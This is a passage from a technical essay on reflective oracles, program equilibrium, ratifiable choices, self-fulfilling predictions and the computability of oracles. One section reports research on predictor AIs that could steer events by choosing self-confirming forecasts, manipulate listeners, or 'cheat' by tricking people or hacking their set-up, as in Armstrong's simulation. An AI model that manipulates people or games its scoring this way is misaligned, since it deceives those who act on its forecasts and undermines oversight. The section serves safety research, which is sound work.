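|---|---|---|
| tails | heads | mismatcher |
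| tails | tails | matcher |
| heads | heads | matcher |
| heads | tails | mismatcher |

The programmers who choose between these designs are therefore playing Matching Pennies themselves. Proof search gives each program a definite move, but the programmers still need to be unpredictable, because one who always chooses the same default will lose to a rival who knows it.

### Oracle agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

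In Matching Pennies, the oracle agents do what game theory recommends, while the proof-searching matcher loses a game it could have won. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the oracle agents do worse. Dividing the earlier payoffs by 3 puts them between 0 and 1. Defecting then gives a player 1 against a cooperator and 1/3 against a defector, while cooperating gives 2/3 and 0, respectively.

Action 1 is defection. Defecting gives a player 1/3 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so E outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2, or 2/3. This is greater than 1/2, so the oracle always answers 1 and both agents defect. Each gets 1/3, whereas two FairBots cooperate and get 2/3 each. Fallenstein acknowledged that the agents would defect and did not present this as desirable.

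The agents defect because each holds the other's action fixed while comparing its own options. To evaluate cooperation, E replaces one agent's output with "cooperate" and leaves the other agent's program unchanged, even if the two agents have identical code. By contrast, when Slepnev's agent assumes it takes an action, the assumption covers every copy of its algorithm, so two identical agents cooperate.

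The oracle agent follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who know that they think alike. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate but does not cause the other to do so, so causal decision theorists recommend defection. Evidential decision theorists recommend cooperation because they treat an action as evidence about the rest of the world.

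The oracle agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It holds the prediction fixed when it compares its actions, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. If action 1 is taking both boxes and we divide the payoffs by the largest possible prize, $1,001,000, then E outputs 1 with a probability of about 0.5005. This is only slightly above 0.5, but a reflective oracle must still answer 1 every time.

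The usual objection is that people who take one box end up richer. According to the encyclopedia entry, causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also accept that before the prediction it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made. The same distinction applies to games between programs, where someone choosing a program to play against FairBot has a good causal reason to submit another FairBot.

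### Choices that remain best once made

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their conditions on the oracle to a test that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss for causal decision theory. A choice is self-ratifying, or ratifiable, if it still maximises expected utility after the person takes into account that she has made it. If the matcher chooses heads against a good predictor, this is evidence that the mismatcher will show tails, so the matcher would rather have chosen tails. Heads therefore fails the test, and tails fails for the same reason. Tossing a coin passes if the opponent cannot predict how it will land.

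The encyclopedia entry gives an older example with a single decision-maker. A man knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight and can spend the night in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where he will be, so choosing either city gives him evidence that the other would be safer, and again only a coin toss is self-ratifying.

Philosophers disagree about what happens after the man tosses his coin. If it comes up Aleppo, going there may not be self-ratifying when he considers it by itself. Two oracle agents playing Matching Pennies don't face this difficulty, because the oracle answers each query independently. An agent that learns it will show heads gains no evidence about the other's move. The other still shows heads with probability 1/2, so heads is as good as tails.

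In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, only defection is self-ratifying. If a player decides to cooperate, she has evidence that her twin will cooperate too, but then she would do better to defect. If she decides to defect, she expects her twin to defect, and defecting is still better than cooperating.

Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, gives a formal definition. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative a′,

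E[u(a) | a] ≥ E[u(a′) | a]

Here E[u(a′) | a] is the expected utility of a′, calculated with the probabilities the person would have after learning that she performs a. In one of Halpern's examples, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it predicts the agent will not choose. Neither box is a ratifiable choice. If the agent can randomize, the only ratifiable act is to choose each box with probability 1/2.

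An oracle agent finds the same answer if the predictor predicts by running the agent's program. Let x be the probability that the agent chooses red. The money is in the red box with probability 1 − x and in the blue box with probability x, so E outputs 1 (for red) with probability 1 − x. This is the equation for the liar machine with threshold 1/2, so x = 1/2.

Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists under two conditions, again using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The first is that randomizing must carry no penalty. The second is that the decision to randomize must not itself be evidence about the world, which means the probabilities given a mixture of acts must be the weighted average of the probabilities given each act.

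Without the first condition, even ordinary games can lack an equilibrium. Halpern describes a version of rock-paper-scissors that charges players a small fee for randomizing. A player who randomizes could always do better by picking a single best response and saving the fee, and no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Matching Pennies.

Halpern changes the rule for the boxes to show why the second condition matters. If the predictor expects the agent to randomize, it now puts the money in the red box. An agent who randomizes would then rather choose red, one who chooses red would rather choose blue, and one who chooses blue would rather choose red, so no act is ratifiable.

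A predictor that relies on a reflective oracle can't follow this rule exactly, because it can't reliably distinguish an agent that always chooses red from one that almost always does. Suppose the predictor classifies the agent as randomizing when the oracle answers 1 at threshold 0 and 0 at threshold 1. If the agent always chooses red, its probability of choosing red equals the upper threshold, so the oracle may give either answer there. As long as the oracle answers 0 at least half the time, the predictor puts the money in the red box at least half the time, and choosing red is a best response. So there is a consistent outcome in which the agent always chooses red and the predictor often mistakes it for an agent that randomizes.

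## Predictions that make themselves true

Some predictions come true because people or programs act on them. The simplest example for a reflective oracle is the oracle-machine version of the truth-teller, a machine M that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the answer, so M = O(M, 1/2). The oracle has three valid answers to this query, whereas the liar machine forces it to toss a fair coin.

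### Three valid answers

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M repeats the answer, so M also outputs 1 with probability x.

- If x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1.
- If x is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, so x = 0.
- If x equals 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, so x can stay at 1/2.

None of these leads to a contradiction. Jessica Taylor's *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses this machine to show that the valid answers can have gaps between them, since 0, 1/2 and 1 work but no value between them does. If M uses another threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the same argument shows that the valid answers are 0, p and 1.

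Taylor gave a less symmetrical example in a comment on *Predictors as Agents*, an online post about AI systems that learn to make predictions. M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3. If the answer is 1, M outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the answer is 0, M outputs 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.9x, which equals the threshold when x = 1/3. If x is above 1/3, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1 and M outputs 1 with probability 0.9. If x is below 1/3, the oracle must always answer 0, so x = 0 and M never outputs 1. The valid values of x are 0, 1/3 and 1.

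Games can have the same structure. Suppose two oracle agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, each gets 1. If both choose 0, each gets 1/2, and if they differ, both get nothing. When the other player chooses 1 with probability y, choosing 1 pays y on average and choosing 0 pays (1 − y)/2. The agent's machine E therefore outputs 1 with probability

(y − (1 − y)/2 + 1)/2 = (3y + 1)/4

This is greater than 1/2 exactly when y is greater than 1/3. So there are three equilibria, in which both players choose 1 with probability 0, 1/3 or 1. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2, 1/3 and 1, respectively. The random equilibrium is the worst because the players choose different numbers in four games out of nine.

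The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which of these answers the oracle gives. By the existence theorem, each answer occurs in some complete reflective oracle, so the same agents could play the game differently with different reflective oracles.

### Jumps, and a shared coin

The gaps between valid answers also make an oracle's behaviour discontinuous. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. It then outputs 1 with probability t if the answer is 0, and t + 0.4 if the answer is 1. If t is below 0.1, the only valid answer is 0. If t is above 0.5, the only valid answer is 1. In between, both are valid, and so is a random answer, but the random answer's probability of being 1 falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. The oracle's answer must therefore jump at some point as t increases gradually from 0 to 0.6. Taylor points out that this makes decision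 problems harder to analyse, because a small change in an agent's policy can abruptly change the oracle's answers.

Her correlated version of reflective oracles removes the gaps. It draws one complete list of definite answers from a probability distribution, instead of randomizing each answer separately. The distribution is reflective if every answer that can occur is correct given that it has occurred. In the coordination game, for example, a single coin toss could give both players a 1 or both a 0. A player who receives a 1 knows that the other also received a 1, so choosing 1 is best. With a fair coin, each player gets 3/4 on average, compared with 1/3 when they randomize independently.

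A coin with any other bias would also work. Taylor proves that any mixture of two reflective distributions is itself reflective, and that for players in a game these distributions are exactly the correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by ignoring their recommendation.

Correlating their moves doesn't help the players in Matching Pennies. The matcher follows a recommendation to show heads only if, given that recommendation, the other player is at least as likely to show heads as tails. The other three recommendations give similar conditions, and all four conditions hold only if the four pairs of moves are equally likely.

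Taylor's construction excludes the truth-teller and the liar themselves, because a machine's query may depend on the answers that other machines receive but not on the distribution of its own answers. Where a loop has several consistent answers, the construction widens the choice, because every mixture of them is also valid.

### Which answer an adjustment process reaches

In her comment, Taylor describes a way to settle on an answer by improving a guess. The procedure starts with any oracle, reflective or not, and runs the machine about a million times. It then moves the oracle 1% of the way towards the one that would have answered correctly about those runs, and repeats this about 10,000 times.

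In her example with threshold 0.3, the oracle can start at x = 0.5. About 45% of the runs output 1, which is more than 30%, so the correct answer is 1 and x moves to 0.505. The next batch contains slightly more 1s, so x rises again. After 100 rounds it is about 0.82, and after 500 it is above 0.99. If x starts below 1/3, the same procedure takes it to 0. If it starts at exactly 1/3, chance variation in the sample soon moves it up or down.

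The table compares the three answers. Log loss penalizes a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The figures are averages in bits, calculated using M's true probability.

| Oracle answers 1 | M outputs 1 | Log loss | Under small adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 0 | attracts |
| 1/3 of the time | 30% | 0.88 | repels |
| always | 90% | 0.47 | attracts |

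From 0.5, the procedure goes to 1, although M would be perfectly predictable at 0. The starting point determines the result, not the loss.

For the liar machine, the procedure moves x toward 1/2. If x is above 1/2, the liar outputs 1 less than half the time, so the correct answer is 0 and x falls. If x is below 1/2, x rises. From any starting point, x ends up within about 0.005 of 1/2 and stays there. So x returns to the random answer in the liar's loop, which is called unstable and has no consistent definite outputs, but moves away from the random answer in the truth-teller's loop.

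Graphing both in the unit square shows why. The liar's graph drops from top to bottom and crosses the diagonal once. The truth-teller's graph rises from bottom to top, so it meets the diagonal at both ends and once in the middle. To the right of the middle crossing, it is above the diagonal, so any small increase in x leads to another increase.

Step size also matters. If the procedure moved all the way to the correct answer each time, the liar's x would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. For a smooth response, a fixed point attracts under full steps if the graph's slope there is between −1 and 1, but under small enough steps the slope only has to be less than 1.

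Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example in which the probability of success varies smoothly with the announced probability. A founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the actual probability matches the announcement. The slopes of the response curve at these points are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby announcements and 0.8 repels them. An announcement slightly below 0.8 makes success slightly less likely than announced, and repeatedly correcting the announcement to match leads down to 0.1.

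Besides adjustment, retraining can sometimes find a fixed point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models that companies repeatedly retrain on data influenced by the models' own predictions. Suppose the average outcome is 3 minus twice the prediction. The only self-consistent prediction is 1, but retraining from 0 gives 3, then −3, then 9, moving further from 1 each time. A penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge, but to a different number. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 3, the predictions settle at 0.6, while the average outcome is 1.8.

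But we can calculate the fixed point from the retraining steps. The first step changes the prediction by 3 and the next by −6, so the slope is −2. The constant is 3, and solving x = 3 − 2x gives x = 1. Hardt proves that two steps are always enough when the response is linear and constant over time, even if retraining would never converge.

### Whether training favours easy predictions

Taylor's procedure was part of an argument about AI. *Predictors as Agents* imagines a system that watches an AI lab through a camera and learns to predict what the camera will record. Researchers read its predictions and act on them, so an accurate prediction has to be a fixed point. The post argues that if there are several fixed points, the system will output the one that gives it the best score. It would then be steering events, although its designers trained it only to predict.

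In one example, Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him and checks the system's prediction. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. According to the post, the system will choose whichever story is simpler to predict. A more extreme possibility is a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave very predictably.

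Taylor objected that nothing about a reflective oracle makes it minimise log loss. For the truth-teller, an oracle that answers at random is as valid as one that always gives the same answer, although its log loss is higher. The post's author replied that training adjusts a general model, such as a neural network, rather than an oracle. Any procedure for finding fixed points would be part of that model, and training would favour procedures that find predictable fixed points. Taylor answered that in the example with threshold 0.3, the adjustment procedure can end at the less predictable of the two attracting answers. She added that a neural network would end at the same answer, because the example involves only a single number.

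The author later concluded that the post's argument was wrong. Suppose the model gives outcome A a probability of 70% and outcome B 30%, and B is easier to predict in detail. Because people act on the predictions, A happens 70% of the time. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the actual frequencies, which they already match, so B's probability does not grow. The author still expected the model to give more weight to fixed points that are simple for it to learn.

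Another commenter argued that the result depends on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that tries many settings at random and keeps the one with the best score would favour predictable outcomes. The author agreed, and added that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its outputs, would do the same. A gradient-based algorithm, which improves predictions a little at a time, would not necessarily do so. The difference is whether training gives the predictor credit for changing the outcomes or takes them as given, as Taylor's procedure does.

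Stuart Armstrong, who has written about AI systems restricted to answering questions, simulated both kinds of training on one loop. The system predicts a number x from −5 to 5, and its loss is the squared difference between x and the outcome. The average outcome is 2x + 2 when x is at most −1, x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1, and follows a downward-curving parabola when x is above 1. This curve has a repelling fixed point at x = −2 and an attracting one at x = 4. The outcome varies randomly around the average, with a standard deviation of 1 when x is −2 and a standard deviation of 4 when x is 4. Predictions in a narrow range around 2.5 represent cheating, where the system uses its prediction to trick people or hack the set-up and so has no error.

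Armstrong compared four designs:

- One ignores its own influence and predicts the average of the outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it converged to 4, where its average loss is 16. In the rest it got stuck at −5, with a loss of 9. Its loss was lower while it was still learning.
- One tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It chose −2 or −3 about equally often, and both have a loss of 1.
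- One does the same with 101 values. It found the cheat at 2.5 and used it from then on.
- One predicts what will happen if nobody sees its answer. In a tenth of the rounds, the simulation replaces the published answer with 0, and the system learns only from those. It converges to 1.

The design that ignores its influence reaches the attracting fixed point, even though the repelling point is more predictable. The designs that compare scores can find the repelling point, but they can also find the cheat. The last design gains nothing from the cheat, which fails when nobody sees the answer. But its answer of 1 is not self-consistent, because publishing it makes the average outcome 2. Heitzig objects to such answers because anyone who reads one is no longer in the situation it describes.

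Apart from the cheat, the lowest loss in Armstrong's example is 0.25, from a forecast of −2.5. This forecast is not a fixed point, because it leads to an average outcome of −3, but its loss is low because the outcome has almost no random variation. Squared error normally rewards honesty, since a forecaster with no influence on the outcome minimises it by reporting the true average. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that such scoring rules do not in general lead to correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome.

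One possible remedy is to ask a different question. Suppose a government orders social distancing if a forecaster says there will probably be many Covid-19 infections, and distancing always prevents them. Then no forecast of infections is correct. But the forecaster can truthfully say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements hold whatever the government does, as long as the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. Similarly, anyone can forecast that the liar machine will output 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0.

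### How much a self-confirming prediction conveys

An oracle's answer might seem to carry no information about a machine that acts on it. One argument is that an oracle can narrow down the future only to the extent that the future does not depend on its answer. If the machine does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the result is random. If it goes along with the answer, there are several fixed points, and the oracle's choice among them is arbitrary.

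The counterargument is that knowing an action will be a fixed point can provide information even when the action depends entirely on the prediction. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two of them are fixed points. Singling out one action takes 100 bits if all of them are possible, but only 1 bit if it must be one of the two fixed points. Knowing that the action will be a fixed point therefore provides 99 bits. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the only equilibrium gives every move the same probability, so knowing it doesn't narrow down the moves.

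The calculation refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that anyone could use such a loop to send a message of their choice. The 99 bits follow from the loop's rules, so a person who could work out its fixed points would already know them. The oracle's choice adds only the last bit. To control the message, someone would have to control either the rules or that choice.

### Reporting every answer

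Heitzig's main concern is that, if several answers are self-consistent, a capable oracle could learn to pick the one that leads to an outcome it favours. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a rule fixes in advance. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people act on all or any part of it, or if the oracle reports nothing. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski about rules whose output can only grow when their input grows.

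If the prediction has no influence, the set contains a single number. In the start-up example, the probability of success is 0.4 when the oracle makes no prediction. This is below the repelling point at 0.8, so repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. The reported set runs from 0.1 to about 0.26, with some scattered values up to 0.4, and leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that must include every self-consistent number gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The designer still has to choose between the two rules, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", but does so before anyone asks the question.

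*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also separates prediction from choice. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published answers never feed back into its training. Separate code selects which answers to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig suggests the smallest-set rule as one such criterion for cases with several fixed points.

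### Choosing the best answer

Other proposals select the answer by its value. StrivingForLegibility suggests giving the predictor the program it has to predict and a list of permissible outputs, ranked by desirability. The predictor looks for the highest-ranked output that it can prove the program will produce, and returns that proof, or an error message if it finds none. The motivating example is RaifBot, which defects against itself because it looks for a proof of the worse outcome. StrivingForLegibility argues that a system cannot keep its goals separate from its beliefs when several predictions would fulfil themselves.

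But the rankings have to agree. Suppose two programs copy whatever they can prove about each other, but one looks for cooperation first and the other for defection. By the rank calculation, the first cooperates at rank 0 and defects at rank 1, while the second does the reverse. From rank 2 upwards, neither can prove anything about the other, so both get an error message.

*Cooperative oracles introduction* outlines a similar idea for reflective oracles. Each machine has a utility function, and a cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some machine better off without making another worse off. For instance, if two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with the same probability as the other, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Under the cooperative oracle, both players cooperate with probability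 1.

This condition would exclude nothing if it applied to all machines at once, because every machine has a counterpart with the opposite utility function. The proposal therefore counts only the machines on which a computation depends, which excludes a third party who wants the two players to defect. The condition also only selects among fixed points. Ordinary oracle agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have just one, mutual defection, so a cooperative oracle can't lead them to cooperate.

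Abram Demski's *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, reduces decision-making to this selection. The agent's belief is a function that takes a probability distribution the agent might adopt and returns what would happen if the agent adopted it. The agent must adopt the fixed point of this function with the highest expected utility. Because the distribution is a fixed point, adopting it does not make it false. In the coordination game, a FixDT agent that expects the other player's probability to match its own would choose 1.

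Such an agent needs no separate list of actions. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident that it will, the robot can turn the motor on by adopting that belief. *On decision-prediction fixed points* likewise suggests that an agent's real decision is which self-fulfilling belief to hold. It gives self-confidence as an example, since people who think they can improve are more likely to try. A commenter objected that people can predict that they will stay in bed and still wish they wouldn't.

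Demski's own doubts are about learning, because the agent sees what happens but not what would have happened under beliefs it didn't adopt. Suppose the world has a good fixed point and a bad one, and the agent gives weight to a false hypothesis that always pulls its probabilities halfway towards the bad one. With enough weight, this hypothesis eliminates the good fixed point. The agent then adopts the bad one, where the false hypothesis and the true one make the same prediction, so no observation can distinguish them.

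Attracting fixed points are easier to learn than repelling ones. If the agent's probability is near an attracting fixed point, the actual probability that results is even nearer, so the evidence supports hypotheses that push towards that point. Near a repelling fixed point, the evidence counts against such hypotheses. But an attracting fixed point can have a much worse outcome than a repelling one.

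Demski illustrates this with a news network that forecasts bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts and the runs keep increasing. The executives could tell reporters to cut every forecast by 10%. But the forecasts would then no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

A later reviewer of the post saw nothing wrong with choosing only among attracting fixed points, and sketched how learning could work. An agent watches two devices without knowing which one responds to its beliefs and which one behaves like a fair coin. If the responsive device exaggerates the agent's beliefs, moving a probability of 0.6 closer to 1, then 0 and 1 are both attracting fixed points. Over time, only that device's record follows the agent's expectations, so the agent learns which device it controls.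 If the responsive device dampens the agent's beliefs instead, the only fixed point is 1/2, so the agent has no choice of fixed points.

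## Machines that never halt, and whether a reflective oracle can be computed

A reflective oracle often has several valid answers about a machine that acts on the oracle's prediction. It has even more freedom when a machine may never halt. Suppose M flips coins and outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. M never consults the oracle, so its chance of outputting 1 is 0.3, but the oracle may treat that chance as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

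### Filling the gap

The two reflection conditions given earlier apply only to machines that always halt with a 0 or a 1. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* states them in a form that covers every machine:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

Only the second condition has changed. It used to require the answer 0 whenever M output 1 with probability less than p, which is equivalent if M always halts. For the M above, the oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above 0.5. Neither condition applies from 0.3 to 0.5.

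The old condition would leave some machines with no consistent answer. Suppose a machine L repeatedly asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 once it receives a 0. If the oracle answers 0 with any positive probability, L is certain to receive a 0 eventually and output 1, so the oracle must always answer 1, which is a contradiction. If the oracle always answers 1, L runs forever and never outputs 1, so the old condition would require the answer 0. The new condition doesn't require that answer, because L never outputs 0 either. Under the new condition, the only consistent result is that the oracle always answers 1 and L never halts.

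The existence proof based on Kakutani's theorem allows for such machines, because its bounds on eval(M) hold whether or not M halts. For our M, they put eval(M) between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle answers as if M output 1 with probability q = eval(M) and 0 otherwise, which divides the 0.2 probability of never halting between the two outputs. If q is 0.3, output 0 gets all of it, and if q is 0.4, each output gets half. This reassignment is M's completion. Every q from 0.3 to 0.5 occurs in some reflective oracle.

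A machine can output 0 and 1 with these completed probabilities without running M. Let q be the completed probability that M outputs 1. The machine generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while it queries the oracle to narrow down q by binary search. It outputs 1 once the random number is definitely below q, or 0 once it is definitely above. Kusum notes that this machine halts with probability 1. Wyeth and colleagues point out that two machines with the same chances of outputting 0 and 1 can have different completions. A machine that copies M by running it may therefore have a different q from M, but the machine that queries the oracle will have the same q.

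### One crossover point or many

The definitions differ in how freely the oracle may answer inside the gap. Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, and Wyeth and colleagues in 2025, require a single threshold q for each machine. The oracle always answers 1 below q and 0 above it, and can randomize only at q. Wyeth and colleagues call this a step reflective oracle. The 2016 definition in *A Formal Solution* lets the oracle answer in any way at every threshold in the gap.

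For example, suppose the oracle tosses a fair coin when the threshold for M is 0.375 but always answers 0 at every other threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. The 2016 definition permits this. A binary search gets 0 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.25, and then reaches 0.375. The search ends at 0.375 if the coin gives 1 and at 0.3 if it gives 0. The 2016 paper takes the average of the possible results as the completed probability, which here is 0.3375. A step oracle can't behave like this, because if it answers 0 at 0.35, it must also answer 0 at 0.375.

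If a machine always halts, the gap shrinks to a single point and the definitions agree. Wyeth and colleagues use the stricter definition because they also consider machines with more than two possible outputs. Each output of such a machine has its own q, and these values must add up to 1.

### Finding an oracle by trial and error

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution* shows that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each of the oracle's probabilities. The guesses converge to the right value, but there is no way to tell when a guess is close.

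The method starts with a numbered list of all possible queries. A partial oracle at level k gives each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1, which must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Level 1 has three partial oracles, which give the first query probability 0, 1/2 or 1. There are 25 at level 2, 729 at level 3 and more than 39 million at level 5, but the number is finite at every level.

The program tests a partial oracle by running the machines in its k queries for at most k steps each. If a machine makes a query that is not among the first k, its run ends without an output. If the partial oracle gives the query a value v, the machine receives a 1 with probability v minus half a grid step, and a 0 with probability 1 − v minus half a grid step. (If either probability would be negative, it is set to 0.) Otherwise the run ends without an output. Subtracting half a step allows for rounding,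 since any probability is within half a step of the nearest grid value.

These runs therefore give lower bounds on how often each machine would output 0 and 1 with any real oracle whose answers round to the partial oracle. The partial oracle passes if it meets the two reflection conditions for its k queries when these bounds are used as the probabilities. The program can always finish the check, because it involves finitely many machines, steps and coin flips.

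Given a partial oracle that passes at level k, the program searches for one that passes at level k + 1 and changes each existing value by at most half a step of the old grid. If there isn't one, the program backtracks and tries another option at an earlier level.

The search can't run out of options because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers to the nearest grid value at each level gives an endless path of partial oracles that all pass. Each level has only finitely many options, so the program can backtrack to it only finitely many times. The program's choice at level 1 eventually becomes permanent, then its choice at level 2, and so on.

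Along the final path, each value can change by at most half a step, then a quarter, then an eighth, so it converges. The estimated probabilities also approach the true ones, because the runs get longer, cover more queries and lose less to rounding. If a machine's true probability of outputting 1 is above p, the check detects this from some level onwards, and the partial oracle must then answer 1. The same reasoning applies to outputs of 0, so the limit is a reflective oracle.

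*A Formal Solution* calls this proof constructive, but the proof relies on the earlier existence theorem to guarantee an endless path. Someone watching the search also cannot tell which choices are permanent, because a partial oracle may have extensions that pass for many levels before reaching a dead end.

### The liar on the grid

The liar machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. To keep the numbers small, suppose its query is among the first three and it halts within three steps. At level 3 the grid consists of multiples of 1/8, so half a grid step is 1/16.

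| Value on the grid | Liar outputs 1 | Liar outputs 0 | Value the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 9/16 | 5/16 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 7/16 | 7/16 | any |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 9/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 15/16 | 0 |

Only 1/2 passes. The other four grid values fail in the same way, as does every value except 1/2 on finer grids. For the truth-teller, which outputs the answer it receives, the values 0, 1/2 and 1 all pass. The search may keep whichever it tries first, unless other queries force it to backtrack.

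Wyeth and colleagues subtract a full grid step instead of half a step, which ensures that the estimated probabilities never fall along the path. The 2016 proof includes this claim, but its half-step margin does not guarantee it, because moving to the next level can lower a value by half a step while the margin shrinks by only a quarter of a step. With the full-step margin, the liar's values 3/8 and 5/8 also pass at level 3. The limit is still 1/2, because at level k only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid pass.

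### Why a reflective oracle does not decide halting

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to arbitrary precision. If one could, a machine T could use it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (T, 1/2). T could then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. As explained earlier, this leads to a contradiction if the estimate is the same on every run and accurate to within 1/3.

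*A Formal Solution* extends this argument to show that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. Suppose a machine D could use any reflective oracle to decide whether ordinary programs halt, with more than a 1/2 chance of being right each time. The proof goes as follows:

1. Give D the limit-computable oracle. For any program, a query about D's output at threshold 1/2 then always returns the right answer, so this oracle can serve as a halting oracle.
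2. T can now estimate the oracle's probabilities. For each guess in the series, it asks whether any later guess differs from it by more than 1/3. This is a halting question, because a program can search for such a guess and halt if it finds one.
3. Since the guesses converge, T eventually reaches one for which the answer is no. That guess is within 1/3 of the true value.
4. T estimates the answer to its own query in this way and does the opposite. All the answers it has used were certain, so T is deterministic and the contradiction above returns.

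A particular reflective oracle can still decide halting. If a machine never halts and never consults the oracle, its completion can be any q from 0 to 1. We can choose a q whose nth binary digit is 1 exactly when the nth program halts. Some reflective oracle has this q, and a binary search can recover the digits, so that oracle decides halting. By the proof above, it cannot be limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues also note that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

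Even for a machine that always halts, finding the exact output probability can require knowing whether another program halts. Let H run a program P and flip a fair coin after each step until it gets heads. If P has halted by then, H outputs 1. Otherwise, H flips the coin once more and outputs 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If P never halts, H outputs 1 with probability 1/2. If P halts at step n, the probability is 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ.

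An oracle that always answered 0 in a tie could therefore use a single query about H at threshold 1/2 to decide whether P halts. A reflective oracle must answer 1 if P halts, but if P never halts it may answer 0 or 1, or randomize. An answer of 0 would prove that P never halts, but the oracle doesn't have to give it. A binary search doesn't help either, because it needs about n queries to distinguish 1/2 from 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ, and nobody knows n in advance.

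The same loss of information occurs without randomness. *The Consistent Guessing Problem Is Easier Than the Halting Problem* studies a task named by Scott Aaronson. Given a machine that returns true, returns false or never halts, an oracle must return the machine's answer if there is one and can return either answer otherwise. No program can do this. But if a machine halts whichever guessing oracle it uses, a search for proofs will eventually confirm that it does. No search can do the same for machines that use a halting oracle, so not every guessing oracle can be converted into a halting oracle. According to a comment on the post, this is a special case of the low basis theorem, a standard result in computability theory.

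### Limiting the running time

The tree search is far too slow to be useful, but reflective oracles have computable substitutes. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* considers oracles that have to be right only about machines that finish within a time limit. Attaching a time limit to each query does not work, because a machine can write down a very large number in very little time. It could query the oracle about a copy of itself with exponentially more time, and that copy could query the oracle about another with more time still. For any program that halts, some copy in this chain would have enough time to run it.

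The post's solution is to stop the time limit from growing along a chain of queries. The resulting oracles are computable, but a commenter who expects the existence proof to work notes that it is not rigorous.

### Simulating an opponent and stopping at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a much simpler alternative for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

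When the program, known as an ε-grounded FairBot, plays against itself, each simulation may start another. But each one has a probability ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost copy cooperates, and so does every copy above it, so the program cooperates with itself with probability 1, even if ε is tiny.

Now consider a contrary version that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and does the opposite. Let x be the probability that it cooperates with itself. Then

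x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x)

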